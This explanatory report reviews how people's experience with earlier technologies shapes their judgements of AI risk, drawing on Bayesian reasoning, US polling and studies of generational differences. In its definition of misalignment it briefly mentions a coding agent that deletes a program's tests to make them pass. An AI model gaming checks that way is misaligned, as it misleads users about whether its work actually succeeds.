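# How experience with past technologies shapes public judgements of AI risk

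## What is a prior about AI risk, and how could past technology shape it?

Public judgements of artificial intelligence (AI) risk are ordinary people's views about the harm AI could do. Researchers call people's own judgement of how dangerous something is "risk perception", and it may differ from the measured danger. People can judge some AI harms from existing cases, such as fake videos in circulation and workers who have lost hours or jobs to software. But no AI system has yet escaped human control and caused a catastrophe, so people have to base their views of that danger on something else.

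People's priors about AI risk probably come partly from their experience with past technologies. Most adults have lived through the arrival of smartphones and social media, and many are glad of one but regret the other. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of American adults said they were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. It is hard to say how much of that concern comes from experience with earlier technology.

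### Priors, evidence and warnings

A person's prior is how likely they think something is before they see a new piece of evidence about it. Someone who gives an AI catastrophe a 1% chance before reading an article on the subject has a prior of 1%. That figure reflects everything the person has learned so far, including through lived experience, which means using, working with or feeling the effects of a technology rather than hearing about it. Lived experience teaches people more about some things than others. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026), a survey of 960 people in the United States, suggests that people can use generative AI (AI that produces text and images) competently without knowing about harmful ways in which companies develop it.

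People also have to decide which past experience is relevant to AI. A reference class is the set of past cases that someone treats as similar enough to judge a new case by. AI fits into many reference classes, such as consumer software, factory automation, and weapons that can kill on a large scale. These classes have different records of harm, so two people with identical memories can arrive at different priors just by putting AI in different classes.

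Misalignment is an AI system pursuing aims that its developers and users did not intend. A small example is a coding agent that is told to make a program pass its tests and deletes the tests. A misalignment warning is a public claim that misaligned AI could cause serious harm or escape human control. In cases of misuse, the system does what its user wants, but the user wants to cause harm. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 52% of Americans were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents doing so.

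How much such a warning should change a listener's judgement depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) illustrates the ratio with medical tests, dividing the share of sick patients who test positive by the share of healthy patients who do. Similarly, if an expert would warn of a danger half the time when it is real and a tenth of the time when it is not, the warning has a ratio of 5. A warning with a ratio of 1 is no evidence either way.

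Bayes' theorem, which takes its name from the eighteenth-century cleric Thomas Bayes, joins the prior to the ratio. It is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. (A horse with odds of 7 to 5 has a 7 in 12 chance of winning.) The rule is then:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

In an invented example, Ruth and Omar hear the same misalignment warning, and both correctly take its likelihood ratio to be 5.

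| | Ruth | Omar |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 1% | 20% |
| Odds before the warning | 1 to 99 | 1 to 4 |
| Odds after multiplying by 5 | 5 to 99 | 5 to 4 |
| Probability after the warning | 5/104, about 5% | 5/9, about 56% |

Omar leaves thinking that a catastrophe is more likely than not. Ruth leaves thinking that it is a long shot, though less of one than before. Both have updated correctly. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, people can agree on how strongly a hypothesis predicts the evidence and still dispute what the evidence shows, because they started from different probabilities. To end up where Omar did, Ruth would need a single piece of evidence with a ratio of about 124, or three independent warnings as good as the one she heard. Independent warnings are hard to get, since three speakers who repeat one argument give her little more evidence than one speaker would.

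Experience with past technologies can set the prior, and it can also change the ratio. A person who remembers many technology scares that came to nothing may think that people give such warnings whether or not the danger is real. The warner's own track record also affects the ratio. If Omar took the ratio to be 1.5 instead of 5, his estimate would rise only to 27%.

### Three things that surveys measure

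Ruth and Omar each had a number in mind. Most people who answer surveys about AI are never asked for one, and the answers they do give are easy to mistake for one.

A prior about AI risk is often a general attitude about whether AI is good or bad on the whole. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) includes an item labelled "AI risk" on whether AI presents an opportunity or a risk to human society, rated from 1 to 7. A high score could come from fear of extinction, dislike of technology firms or worry about one's job.

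Worry about a specific harm is narrower than a general view of AI. YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 US citizens about both in the spring. Overall, 46% expected AI's effects on society to be negative and 31% expected them to be positive. When asked about specific harms, 81% were at least somewhat concerned about deepfakes (fabricated video and audio), and 45% about AI causing the end of the human race. At least 35% (81 minus 46) were therefore concerned about deepfakes without expecting AI to be bad for society overall. The wording of the harm also matters. Six months later, the Quinnipiac University Poll found 73% concerned about human survival. Some of the gap between 45% and 73% may be a real change in opinion, but Quinnipiac's phrase "could potentially threaten human survival" is a milder claim than ending the human race, and 18% of YouGov's respondents chose the option of saying they were not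 sure.

The probability a person assigns to a harm is different from how much they worry about it. Someone can worry a lot about a 2% chance and little about a likely harm. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), a poll of 3,008 registered US voters by the magazine The Argument, 27% called it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. Ratings of risk are also a poor substitute for probabilities. In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024), 1,100 members of the public judged projections about AI on 71 topics. Their ratings of risk were only weakly correlated with how likely they thought a projection was to come true (0.21, where 0 is no relation and 1 a perfect one), but strongly and negatively correlated with their overall opinion of it (−0.75). This is not a clean test,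 because respondents judged how likely the development was, not how likely it was to cause harm. Still, they seem to have used "risky" to mean something closer to "bad" than to "probable".

Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, asked for a probability separately from confidence and priority. Their 89 respondents answered before and after a Harvard talk and discussion about a book arguing that advanced AI would kill everyone. The median estimate of the probability that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment, if companies went largely unimpeded, rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band. The respondents had chosen to attend, and Soares both gave the talk and co-wrote the study, so these levels are no guide to the public's views. How much people already knew about the topic had no significant relation to their starting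 estimates, yet 60% of those who knew a little raised their estimate, and none of the ten self-described experts did. Differences in priors therefore do not explain why one group moved and the other did not. Perhaps the experts had heard the arguments before, which would put the talk's likelihood ratio near 1 for them. Perhaps, as Kestin and Soares suggest, newcomers felt some pressure to agree with the speaker.

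The researchers' scale also had a lowest band of "under 5%". Ruth would have ticked it both before and after the warning, so they would have recorded no change in her. Omar would have jumped to "roughly a coin flip".

### Three routes from past technology to a view of AI

Experience with earlier technologies could shape a person's view of AI through learning, transfer or comfort. All three can operate in the same person, but they lead to different predictions.

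Learning means looking at how earlier technologies turned out and expecting AI to turn out in a similar way. In effect, the person picks a reference class, counts the bad outcomes and treats the proportion as a prior. On this account, the evidence is how the technologies turned out, not how much the person used them. A father who never opened a social media account but watched his daughter struggle with hers has the relevant evidence. A cohort, meaning people born in the same period who met the same technologies at the same age, should share a view of AI to the extent that its members saw the same outcomes. News that one old technology did more harm than people thought should shift the prior of someone generalising from two cases much more than that of someone generalising from twenty. The evidence should also bear mainly on similar questions. Ten bad years of social media are evidence about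 how companies and regulators behave, but much weaker evidence about whether a machine might pursue aims of its own.

In transfer, AI reminds a person of something they already like or distrust, and they apply that judgement to AI without tallying past cases. Researchers call this spillover. For example, a user who distrusts a social media company may distrust the chatbot it adds to its app before using it. If transfer is at work, resemblance should matter more than the full record of past technologies. Interviewers who mention Facebook before asking about AI should get gloomier answers than interviewers who mention dishwashers, even from people with the same history. People are also more likely to transfer a general attitude than a probability. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen, 2025) cites work by O'Shaughnessy and colleagues in which "techno-skepticism", an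 outlook that includes the belief that new technologies serve profits more than people, was a strong predictor of support for AI applications. That result could reflect transfer, but it would look the same if the sceptics had learned their scepticism from technologies that really did let them down.

Research on technology acceptance, which predicts whether people will adopt a technology from its perceived usefulness, ease of use and related beliefs, suggests that people become comfortable with a technology by using it. Years with phones and apps make the next screen feel ordinary, and a few weeks with a chatbot do the same for chatbots. If so, worry should fall as use rises, and fall most for things close to that use. Palm and colleagues found a similar pattern in a survey of 1,330 US adults in May 2024. On seven-point scales, experience with an AI writing tool was associated with 0.26 points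 less worry about eight specific outcomes and 0.86 points more support for developing AI further. They also report a study by Horowitz and colleagues in which knowledge and experience of AI were associated with more support for self-driving cars and autonomous surgery, but not for autonomous weapons.

Of the three, comfort is the weakest evidence about loss of control. A chatbot that helps with a cover letter today is about equally probable whether or not some later system will escape human control, so a pleasant experience with it has a likelihood ratio close to 1. That experience may still be very good evidence that chatbots are useful.

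### Why a correlation cannot pick out the route

If a survey finds that people with more experience of technology worry less about AI, learning could explain it, provided those people have mostly seen technologies turn out well. Transfer could also explain it, if they like their devices and AI resembles those devices, and so could comfort. But the same result would appear if experience had no effect and calmer people chose to use more technology. Palm and colleagues controlled for gender, education, trust in science and several other differences between respondents, which rules out some rival explanations. But they surveyed each person only once, so they could not tell whether the use or the calm came first.

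Even the direction of the correlation is unsettled. In an older YouGov poll, frequent users of AI tools were more concerned than people who never used them that AI would end the human race, with 63% of frequent users at least somewhat concerned. The two groups were almost equally concerned about nuclear weapons, at 70% and 69%. Palm and colleagues' eight outcomes did not include extinction, so the two findings may both be right. Frequent users could be comfortable with current AI tools but worried about future ones because they have seen how capable AI already is. Or people who follow AI news closely may both use the tools and hear the warnings.

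A correlation near zero is also hard to interpret. According to *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026), most studies predict a single attitude from people's characteristics and report the average effect, a method that cannot detect groups whose concerns follow different patterns. If experience left half of heavy users trusting and the other half regretful, the average would show no effect even though experience had shaped all of them. Another YouGov survey, about technology in general, found that 43% of people who had ever worked in the technology industry were concerned that some technology would end the human race, compared with 41% of all Americans. Working in the industry may have no effect on this concern, or it may raise it in some people and lower it in others, so that the effects cancel out in the overall percentage.

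To tell the routes apart, researchers have to change one thing at a time. They could give people new facts about how an earlier technology turned out and see whether their estimates of AI risk change in proportion. They could vary which technology people have in mind when asked about AI. Or they could randomly assign some people to use an AI tool for a month and compare them with those who did not.

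## Which earlier technologies do people compare AI with?

Learning and transfer both require a person to connect AI with an earlier technology. Pollsters rarely ask about that connection directly. Instead, they ask whether AI is one more invention in a familiar series, or have people rate it alongside phones, computers and social media.

### One more invention, or something new

In June 2025 the polling company Gallup asked US adults to choose between two descriptions of AI. According to Gallup's *AI*, 49% chose "just the latest in a long line of technological advancements", which "humans will learn to use to improve their lives and society". Another 49% chose the description of AI as "very different from the technological advancements that came before" and as something that "threatens to harm humans and society".

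Both options combine a claim about novelty with a claim about harm. Someone who expects AI to be like social media, a familiar kind of product that does a lot of damage, would agree with half of each. So would someone who thinks AI is unprecedented and will cure cancer. The even split therefore does not mean that half of Americans see AI as an ordinary technology.

Answers to Gallup's other questions suggest that many people held mixed views. Of the adults surveyed, 59% expected AI to have more impact on society than the smartphone, 57% more than the computer, 56% more than the internet and 52% more than the telephone had when it was introduced. Since 49% chose the hopeful description of AI as just the latest advancement, at least 8% chose it and also expected AI to have more impact than the smartphone. Similarly, 64% planned to avoid using AI for as long as possible, so at least 13% planned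 this and also chose the hopeful description.

In the same poll, 59% expected AI to reduce the need for humans to do important or creative tasks, so many who chose the second description may have been thinking of jobs.

Answers varied little by age or gender but a lot by how often people used AI. Among people who used generative AI every day, 71% chose "advancement", compared with 35% of people who never used it. This 36-point gap was wider than the gap between users and non-users of virtual assistants such as Alexa (27 points) or smart devices such as fitness trackers (about 20 points). Gallup suggested that acceptance may grow as more people use AI, but people who already saw AI as ordinary may have been readier to try it (a selection effect).

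A year later Gallup and Bentley University asked a different question, so their results don't measure whether the 49–49 split has moved, but they make Gallup's suggestion look less likely. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 70% of adults called themselves somewhat or extremely knowledgeable about AI, up from 64% in 2024. Over the last year of that period, the share who thought AI does more harm than good rose from 31% to 39%, with another 52% saying it does equal amounts of both. Individual users may still have warmed to AI while news about jobs made the public as a whole more negative. The share expecting AI to reduce the number of US jobs rose from 73% to 79%.

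### Where AI ranks among older technologies

Gallup asked how AI's impact compares in size with that of earlier inventions, but not whether those inventions had been good for people. In February and March, YouGov asked 2,177 US citizens to rate the effects of six technologies on society and on their own lives (*Technology and Its Effects*, 2026).

| Technology | Own life: positive | Own life: negative | Society: positive | Society: negative |
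|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computers | 72% | 5% | 77% | 5% |
| The internet | 72% | 8% | 65% | 16% |
| Smartphones | 66% | 13% | 61% | 21% |
| Television | 55% | 9% | 56% | 15% |
| Social media | 35% | 30% | 26% | 53% |
| AI | 30% | 26% | 29% | 43% |

The remaining respondents answered "neither" or "not sure". Some of the figures for negative answers are sums of two rounded shares, so they may be off by a percentage point.

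People rate AI and social media very differently from the other four technologies. Novelty alone does not explain the gap, since Americans adopted smartphones and social media in the same years and now rate them very differently. Ratings also vary too much between technologies to reflect a single favourable or hostile attitude to technology, so most people seem to judge technologies one at a time, or at least in groups.

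People rate the effects of AI and social media on their own lives almost equally. The net rating, the share of positive answers minus the share of negative ones, is +4 for AI and +5 for social media. For effects on society, social media rates worse, at −27 against −14 for AI. Fewer people have made up their minds about AI. When asked about their own lives, 44% of respondents said AI's effects had been neither positive nor negative or that they were not sure, compared with 35% for social media. People have had about two decades to judge social media, but only a few years to judge chatbots.

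YouGov's question was about the effects AI has had so far. In April, for *Technology and Society* (2026), YouGov asked 1,120 US citizens what effects they expected AI to have on society, and 32% expected positive effects and 45% negative. Both figures are within three points of those for AI's effects so far. People may expect AI's effects to continue as they have been, or they may be answering both questions from one general attitude to AI.

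The Searchlight Institute, a US think tank, also found that people rated AI about the same as social media. In its August 2025 survey, AI had a net rating of +8, social media +7 and mobile phones +68. Yet the median respondent ranked AI level with the smartphone in importance. The technology people place AI beside can therefore depend on whether they are asked how good it is or how much it matters.

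Surveys differ on whether Americans rate AI much as they rate social media. Deseret News reports that in the American Family Survey, 22% of respondents rated AI as positive and 21% as negative, compared with 15% and 34% for social media. The two net ratings were 20 points apart, against one point in the Searchlight survey.

People who have worked in the technology industry may draw these distinctions more sharply, but YouGov did not publish their ratings of the six technologies from its February and March survey. In that survey, 5% of respondents worked in the industry and another 11% had done so in the past. This group was less concerned than other people about technology's effects on attention span (64% against 72%) and physical health (52% against 59%), and about as concerned as the public as a whole about misinformation (86% against 84%). Within the group, 54% thought it likely that a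 technology would eventually become more intelligent than people, compared with 46% of all Americans. The group contains only about 350 people, so its margin of error is around seven points, and none of these differences is much larger than chance could produce.

### What people picture when they hear "AI"

Ratings of "AI" are hard to compare with ratings of "television" because people differ more over what "AI" refers to. For *What do Americans think AI is?* (2026), Pew Research Center asked 5,119 US adults to say in their own words which technology first came to mind when they thought of AI. Chatbots were the most common answer, at 29%. Robots or science fiction (including films such as *The Terminator*) were named by 8%, images and videos by 7%, and generative AI or language models by 6%.

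Only 4% of Pew's respondents thought first of the internet or of technology in general, such as computers or phones, when they heard "AI", and 3% thought of search engines. Pew published only the categories named by at least 3% of respondents, and social media is not among them. Few people, then, seem to think first of social media, even though they rate it and AI alike in some polls. This is limited evidence about which technologies people compare AI with, because Pew asked what AI is, not what it resembles. Someone could picture a chatbot and still judge it the way they judge Facebook.

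The people who pictured a film robot are hard to explain with any theory based on lived experience. They have encountered plenty of technology, but they know what they call AI from films.

Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) came closer to asking for a comparison in *From tools to thieves*. Between May 2023 and August 2024, they asked nearly 13,000 Americans for the best metaphor for how AI works, in the form "AI is like … because …". Software grouped the 11,790 usable answers by meaning, and the researchers then merged the groups by hand into 20 common metaphors.

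The most frequent comparisons were with a tool, such as a calculator or a Swiss Army knife (10%), a brain (10%), a search engine (9%), an assistant (8%), a robot (8%) and a computer (7%). If tools, search engines and computers all count as earlier technologies, about a quarter of people compared AI with one. Others compared it with a library, a genie, a child or a dog in training. Over the study period, comparisons with computers and search engines became less common, while comparisons with teachers, friends and assistants became more common. By the researchers' measure, the share of metaphors that made AI sound human rose by 34%. The answers stop in August 2024, so these trends may have changed since.

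Few of the metaphors suggest danger. Answers were friendly in tone on average in every group except "thief", which made up 0.5% of answers. A group that Cheng and colleagues called "lifeform", for things that grow and might get beyond human control, made up 2%. One respondent likened AI to a tame wolf, "really cool" but potentially dangerous. Some of the other 98% may have shared this worry, since respondents were asked how AI works and were not prompted to discuss harm.

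The comparison with a search engine partly reflects a belief about how chatbots work. Mishra (2026), in *How do people think AI works?*, discusses a Searchlight survey question about what a system like ChatGPT does when asked something. Of respondents, 45% thought it looks up the exact answer in a database, and 21% thought it follows a script of prewritten responses. Only 28% gave the right answer, that it guesses what words should come next from patterns it has learned. Regular users did no better, at 27%.

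People who think of ChatGPT as a database, like a more talkative Google, might be baffled by warnings about misaligned or runaway AI, because a database has no aims and so cannot pursue the wrong ones. Using ChatGPT every day would not necessarily correct this mistake. They might still worry a great deal about false information, because a database can be wrong.

### How the meaning of "AI" changes poll results

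Two polls in 2025 seemed to contradict each other. Ipsos found that 42% of Americans agreed that AI products and services have more benefits than drawbacks, while 41% disagreed. Pew found that 50% were concerned about AI and 10% were excited. *What Do People Really Think About AI?*, from the polling newsletter Second Raven, investigated why the results differed by putting the Ipsos question to 500 US adults in October 2025. An AI interviewer then asked them what they had been picturing when they answered.

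Most respondents had thought of tools like ChatGPT, but some had thought of fitness trackers, search algorithms or medical tools. They differed more in whether they had considered effects on society, such as lost jobs, surveillance or the power of large companies. Some 36% had done so to some extent, while the rest had considered only effects on individuals, such as whether AI saves time.

| What respondents considered | More benefits than drawbacks | Disagreed |
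|---|---|---|
| Only effects on individuals | 62% | 10% |
| Some effects on society | 31% | 39% |
| Everyone | 50% | 20% |

Second Raven's conclusion that what people had in mind entirely determined their answers is too strong. The interviewer asked what they had in mind only after they had answered, so some may have supplied reasons to fit their answers. People who think about society unprompted probably also differ from others in their politics or how much news they follow, and reminding a contented ChatGPT user about job losses might not make them critical of AI. Second Raven's overall result was also much more positive than Ipsos's on the same question, and what people pictured cannot explain that difference unless the two samples pictured different things.

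YouGov asked the same people about technologies' effects on their own lives and on society. The share who rated AI's effects as negative rose from 26% for their own lives to 43% for society, so answers depended on whether the question was about themselves or society. The rise was larger for social media, from 30% to 53%, but there was no rise for computers.

The use that people have in mind makes at least as much difference. In a 2026 survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania, 57% expected AI to have a positive impact on medical research, but only 19% expected one on the economy, 17% on mental health and 5% on relations between the United States and China. A poll about AI in hospitals and a poll about AI in the economy could therefore both be accurate and still give very different impressions of what Americans think of AI.

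Even the word "technology" shifts in this way. YouGov asked whether technology's effects on society had been positive in both of its surveys, in the same words. 49% said yes in February and March, and 59% in April. The difference is too big to be sampling error alone, and it seems unlikely that Americans became so much fonder of technology in two months. The April questionnaire, as YouGov published it, opened by asking employed people how much of their work involved computers, the best-liked technology of the six. That may have put them in a good mood about the rest. (YouGov left dozens of questions out of both publications, so something else may have come in between.)

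The metaphors people use for AI are also related to how much they trust it. Cheng and colleagues could explain 12% of the variation in trust from people's demographics, their use of AI tools and the date. Adding the metaphors, along with measures of how human, warm and competent each one made AI sound, raised this to 21%. People who compared AI with a god or a brain tended to trust it more, and people who compared it with a thief trusted it less. Here too the attitude may come first, since someone who already resents AI is more likely to compare it with a thief. But experiments on other topics suggest that a metaphor can change a judgement. In work that Cheng and colleagues cite, people who read about crime as a virus preferred rehabilitation to punishment more often than people who read about it as a beast.

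### Why similar ratings do not prove a comparison

In YouGov's survey, 53% rated social media's effect on society as negative and 43% rated AI's as negative. The published totals don't establish that people carried their judgement of social media over to AI, because that theory depends on how many people rated both negatively. That overlap could be anywhere from zero, which is very unlikely, to 43%.

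Even if the overlap turned out to be large, people might have reached the two judgements separately. A mother might dislike social media because it disrupted her daughter's sleep, and dislike AI because her employer has stopped hiring illustrators. Or both judgements might come from people's view of the companies. Some of the same firms make both products, and in YouGov's survey Americans split 47% to 46% on whether they trust technology companies to use technology responsibly.

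YouGov asked every respondent about all six technologies, so its data could help show whether people connect AI with social media. A researcher could check whether people who rate social media badly also rate AI badly, and whether social media ratings predict AI ratings better than television ratings do. If television ratings predicted AI ratings just as well, the most likely explanation would be general pessimism about technology or a habit of ticking the same box each time. If social media ratings were much better predictors, people might be connecting the two technologies, although distrust of the companies behind them could produce the same result.

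It would be more direct to ask people which technology they compare AI with and why. One of Cheng and colleagues' respondents wrote that the arrival of AI felt like "when smartphones took over", and expected it to show amazing capabilities but "make everyone lazier and less capable over time". This person named an earlier technology, said how it had turned out and predicted the same for AI, as someone learning from past technology would. But the prediction is about laziness, and smartphones gave this respondent no experience of a machine that resists control.

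## Do generations and countries with different technological histories judge AI differently?

Age and country roughly indicate which technologies a person has lived with, and pollsters nearly always record both. A 70-year-old American was already an adult when personal computers went on sale, while a 20-year-old has never lived without search engines. If such experience shapes views of AI, these age groups should differ on average, and so should people in countries where phones and the internet brought very different changes.

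### Do people trust what came before them?

The novelist Douglas Adams gave a popular version of this idea in a 1999 essay that Hertzmann (2022) quotes in *Status Quo Bias*. He wrote that anything already around when you are born seems normal, anything that appears while you are between 15 and 35 is exciting and you may make a career of it, and anything that appears later goes against the natural order.

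There is some evidence that people come to see familiar technologies as normal. In interviews for *Am I representative (of my age)?*, older people either did not count washing machines, stoves and fridges as technology or took them for granted. One woman in her seventies expected her grandchildren to feel the same way about today's devices.

*The Golden Age Is Behind Us* (Smiley and Fisher, 2022) tested the idea in four studies with 2,454 adults from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. In three of the studies, participants rated the effects of real technologies on society from −3 (negative) to +3 (positive). They saw the year of each invention and a link to its Wikipedia page, according to Klement on Investing's *Good old times, innovation edition*. The older people were when a technology appeared, the worse they tended to rate it. In Nautilus' *Why Are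 People Biased Against New Technology?* (2022), Fisher said the studies covered more than 60 technologies and described the trend as gradual, with no sudden drop at a person's birth year.

That correlation has several possible causes. People who were older when a technology appeared were born earlier, are judging a more recent technology, or both. Older people might be more pessimistic about everything, and some recent technologies might really have done more harm.

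The remaining study, an experiment by Smiley and Fisher, avoided this problem by changing only a technology's date. All participants read that aerogel, a real but obscure ultralight material, was now in wide use. Half were told that it dated from 15 years before their own birth, and half that it dated from 15 years after, so a 40-year-old in 2020 would have read either 1965 or 1995. Participants who thought aerogel was older than they were rated its effect on society more highly. The difference was about a quarter of a point, which is a quarter of the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the ratings are (d = 0.25).

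Even if this effect is real, participants were reacting to a date, not to lived experience, since hardly anyone in the experiment had knowingly used aerogel. The experiment also didn't test Adams's claim about people over 35, because nobody read that aerogel had arrived when they were middle-aged.

Trusting older technologies may also be partly reasonable. The two dates given for aerogel were 30 years apart, and people have had more time to find faults in a material that has been widely used for decades. Fisher similarly told Nautilus that a bias towards older things lets time sort out what is worth keeping. If that is why people preferred the older aerogel, they were treating a long record as evidence, and chatbots don't yet have one.

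### A replication that settles little

Wu (2025) repeated the aerogel experiment in *Replication of Study 1 by Smiley & Fisher (2022, Psychological Science)* with 396 paid participants recruited through Prolific. People who read that aerogel was older than they were rated it 1.15 on average, and the others rated it 1.04. The effect size was 0.10, and its 95% interval, the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well, was −0.10 to 0.30.

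That interval includes both zero and Smiley and Fisher's figure of 0.25, so Wu could neither confirm that the date matters nor rule out the original result. Even if the true effect were exactly 0.25, an experiment with about 200 people in each group would miss it about 30% of the time.

The original estimate was also imprecise. A sample of about 400 gives an interval of roughly 0.05 to 0.45, which overlaps heavily with Wu's. The simple average of the two results, about 0.17, is probably a little high because journals are more likely to publish experiments that find an effect.

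Some of Wu's participants may not have believed the date. Seventy already knew about aerogel, and 37 gave the wrong answer when she asked whether it was older than they were. Excluding both groups left 298 people and hardly changed the effect size (0.11). Wu had planned for an effect of 0.3, slightly larger than the one she was trying to replicate. Detecting an effect of 0.10 four times out of five would require about 3,100 people.

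Wu also looked at whether people simply prefer older technologies. If they do, older participants should have rated aerogel more highly, because they read earlier dates for it. The correlation between age and rating was close to zero (−0.03). This is only weak evidence against such a preference, since older people may be more negative in general, which could have hidden it.

### Growing up with a technology

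Protzko and Schooler (2023), in *What I didn't grow up with is dangerous*, studied experience more directly. In December 2019 they gave 1,500 US adults a list of 24 things, from novels and radio to social media. Participants ticked the ones they had experienced while growing up and, separately, the ones they thought were contributing to a decline in today's youth.

People blamed newer items more. Social media was blamed by 73%, the internet by 59% and smartphones by 54%, compared with 31% for television, 5% for radio and 2% for novels. Complaints about radio and novels were once common, and complaints about phones may fade too, but these figures can't show whether people got used to a harm or were wrong about it.

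Protzko and Schooler compared answers within each person, asking whether people were more likely to blame things they had grown up without than things they had grown up with. Suppose a participant, Joan, grew up with radio and television but without video games or social media. If she is gloomy about young people in general, she will blame many things. Comparing her with a cheerful 25-year-old would mix up the effects of her gloom and her experience. Comparing her own answers with each other avoids this problem because her gloom affects both sets.

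By this method, people were nine percentage points less likely to blame something if they had grown up with it. Part of that gap arises because the things people grew up without are mostly new, and nearly everyone blames new things more, including people who grew up with them. When Protzko and Schooler adjusted for how often people blamed each item overall, the gap fell to four points. They wrote that the relationship "did not change", though the gap had more than halved. Their larger headline figure, a 56% increase in the belief that something corrupts the young, appears to be based on the nine-point gap.

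A four-point difference is still measurable, but selection effects could produce it. Parents who distrust video games keep them out of the house and may pass on the distrust. The question was also leading, because participants were told that children appeared to be in decline and asked for the causes.

Protzko and Schooler also reported that people's answers changed if they had first been asked about their own childhoods. In the abstract they write that this reminder weakened the link between experience and blame, but in the results the link is stronger after the reminder, so it would be unwise to rely on this finding.

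People also don't necessarily like a technology they grew up with. Among people who grew up with social media, 66% said it was corrupting the young. Today's children, if they grow up with chatbots, may be somewhat less alarmed by them than their parents are, but most may still be alarmed.

### Young adults have stopped being the optimists

The birth-date version of the theory gives no clear prediction about AI, because the prediction depends on when AI is taken to have begun. Everyone old enough to answer a poll was alive before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, but researchers have used the phrase "artificial intelligence" since the 1950s. Fisher's gradual version is easier to test, because it predicts that concern rises steadily with age.

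For several years, generations did judge AI differently. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) gives results by age for a question Pew Research Center has asked since 2021, on whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited. It also gives the share who expect AI to reduce the number of US jobs over the next 20 years.

| Age | More concerned, 2021 | More concerned, 2024 | More concerned, 2026 | Expect fewer jobs, 2024 | Expect fewer jobs, 2026 |
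|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 31% | 39% | 55% | 61% | 73% |
| 30–49 | 34% | 47% | 51% | 66% | 74% |
| 50–64 | 41% | 56% | 47% | 69% | 72% |
| 65 and over | 43% | 59% | 59% | 58% | 63% |

In 2024 concern was higher in each older age group, as Fisher's trend would suggest. By June 2026, however, the youngest adults were more often concerned than people aged 50 to 64. Only 11% of the youngest adults were more excited than concerned, down from 25% in 2021. Tests of the theory in 2024 and 2026 would therefore have given opposite results.

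How the age groups rank also depends on the question. *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a February 2026 Pew survey that asked about AI's impact over the next 20 years. Of adults under 30, 48% expected the impact on society to be negative, compared with 35% of those over 65. So the oldest group was the most concerned about AI in daily life but the least likely to predict that it would harm society. This is partly because 21% of over-65s said they were not sure, an option that the question about concern didn't include.

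Under-30s are wary of AI even though most of them use it. In the same survey, 66% used chatbots, compared with 23% of over-65s. Under-30s were almost evenly divided on whether chatbots helped (25%) or hurt (20%) their own creativity, while older groups clearly leaned towards "helped".

Gallup's *The AI Paradox* (2026) covers more than 1,500 Americans aged 14 to 29. In a year, the share who said AI made them excited fell by 14 points to 22%, and the share who felt hopeful fell by nine points to 18%. The share who felt angry rose by nine points to 31%. Use of AI barely changed, with about half using it at least weekly in both years, so it can't explain the change in mood. Even among daily users, excitement fell by 18 points.

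### Jobs, social media or something else?

Concern about jobs is the most obvious alternative explanation. In Axios' *Gen Z's fading AI hype* (2026), Gallup researcher Zach Hrynowski suggested that poorer prospects for entry-level workers may explain Gen Z's anger. In an Axios-Generation Lab poll, reported in Axios' *AI optimism fades among young adults*, about 27% of Americans aged 18 to 34 believed that they or someone they knew had lost a job because of AI. In Europe, a European Commission survey found that younger, poorer and less educated workers feared displacement most, according to The Next Web's *Most Americans under 30 are now more worried than excited about AI* (2026).

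Pew's figures fit this explanation fairly well. Between 2024 and 2026, the share expecting fewer jobs rose by 12 points among under-30s, eight among those aged 30 to 49, five among over-65s and three among those aged 50 to 64. Concern about AI changed by +16, +4, 0 and −9 points in those groups respectively, so they rank the same on both measures. But four age groups are very few, and people becoming more negative about AI in general could have raised both job pessimism and concern.

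People's beliefs about job losses affect how they judge AI even if those beliefs are wrong, so a graduate who can't find work and blames AI will be wary of it whatever the real cause. Axios notes that research finds far fewer losses to AI than people suppose, and that remote work or employers' reluctance to train beginners may also have reduced hiring of young white-collar workers.

The timing counts against social media as an alternative cause. Today's under-30s had it in their teens, and some may have learned from it that a popular new product can turn out badly. But Americans who were under 30 in 2021 had also grown up with social media, or at least had it as teenagers. They were then the age group most excited about AI, so they weren't yet applying any such lesson to it.

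A weaker version of the theory is still possible. Experience of social media might not have made young people wary of AI in advance, but it might have made them more likely to believe later bad news about AI. Testing this would require comparing young people who regret social media with those who don't, which neither McClain and Park nor Gallup did.

### Age, period and cohort

Three kinds of effect might explain why opinions differ by age. An age effect comes from growing older, as when people become more cautious in later life. A period effect comes from events that reach everyone at about the same time, such as the release of ChatGPT. A cohort effect comes from when people were born, and so from the technologies they grew up with. Only a cohort effect would support the idea that technological history shapes views of AI.

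A person's year of birth is the year of the survey minus their age, so a researcher can't hold two of these constant and vary the third. Suppose a researcher has an account of how the three affect concern about AI. A second account could be the same except that it adds one point of concern for every year of age, subtracts one for every calendar year, and adds one for every year of birth. For someone aged 40 in 2026 and born in 1986, the changes are +40, −2026 and +1986, which add up to zero, as they do for everyone else. The two accounts therefore fit every possible survey equally well, although they disagree about how ageing affects concern.

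Interviewing the same people every year doesn't separate the effect of ageing from the effect of changing times, because everyone gets a year older each year. Researchers have to make an assumption, for instance that getting five years older has little effect in itself on what a 25-year-old thinks of AI.

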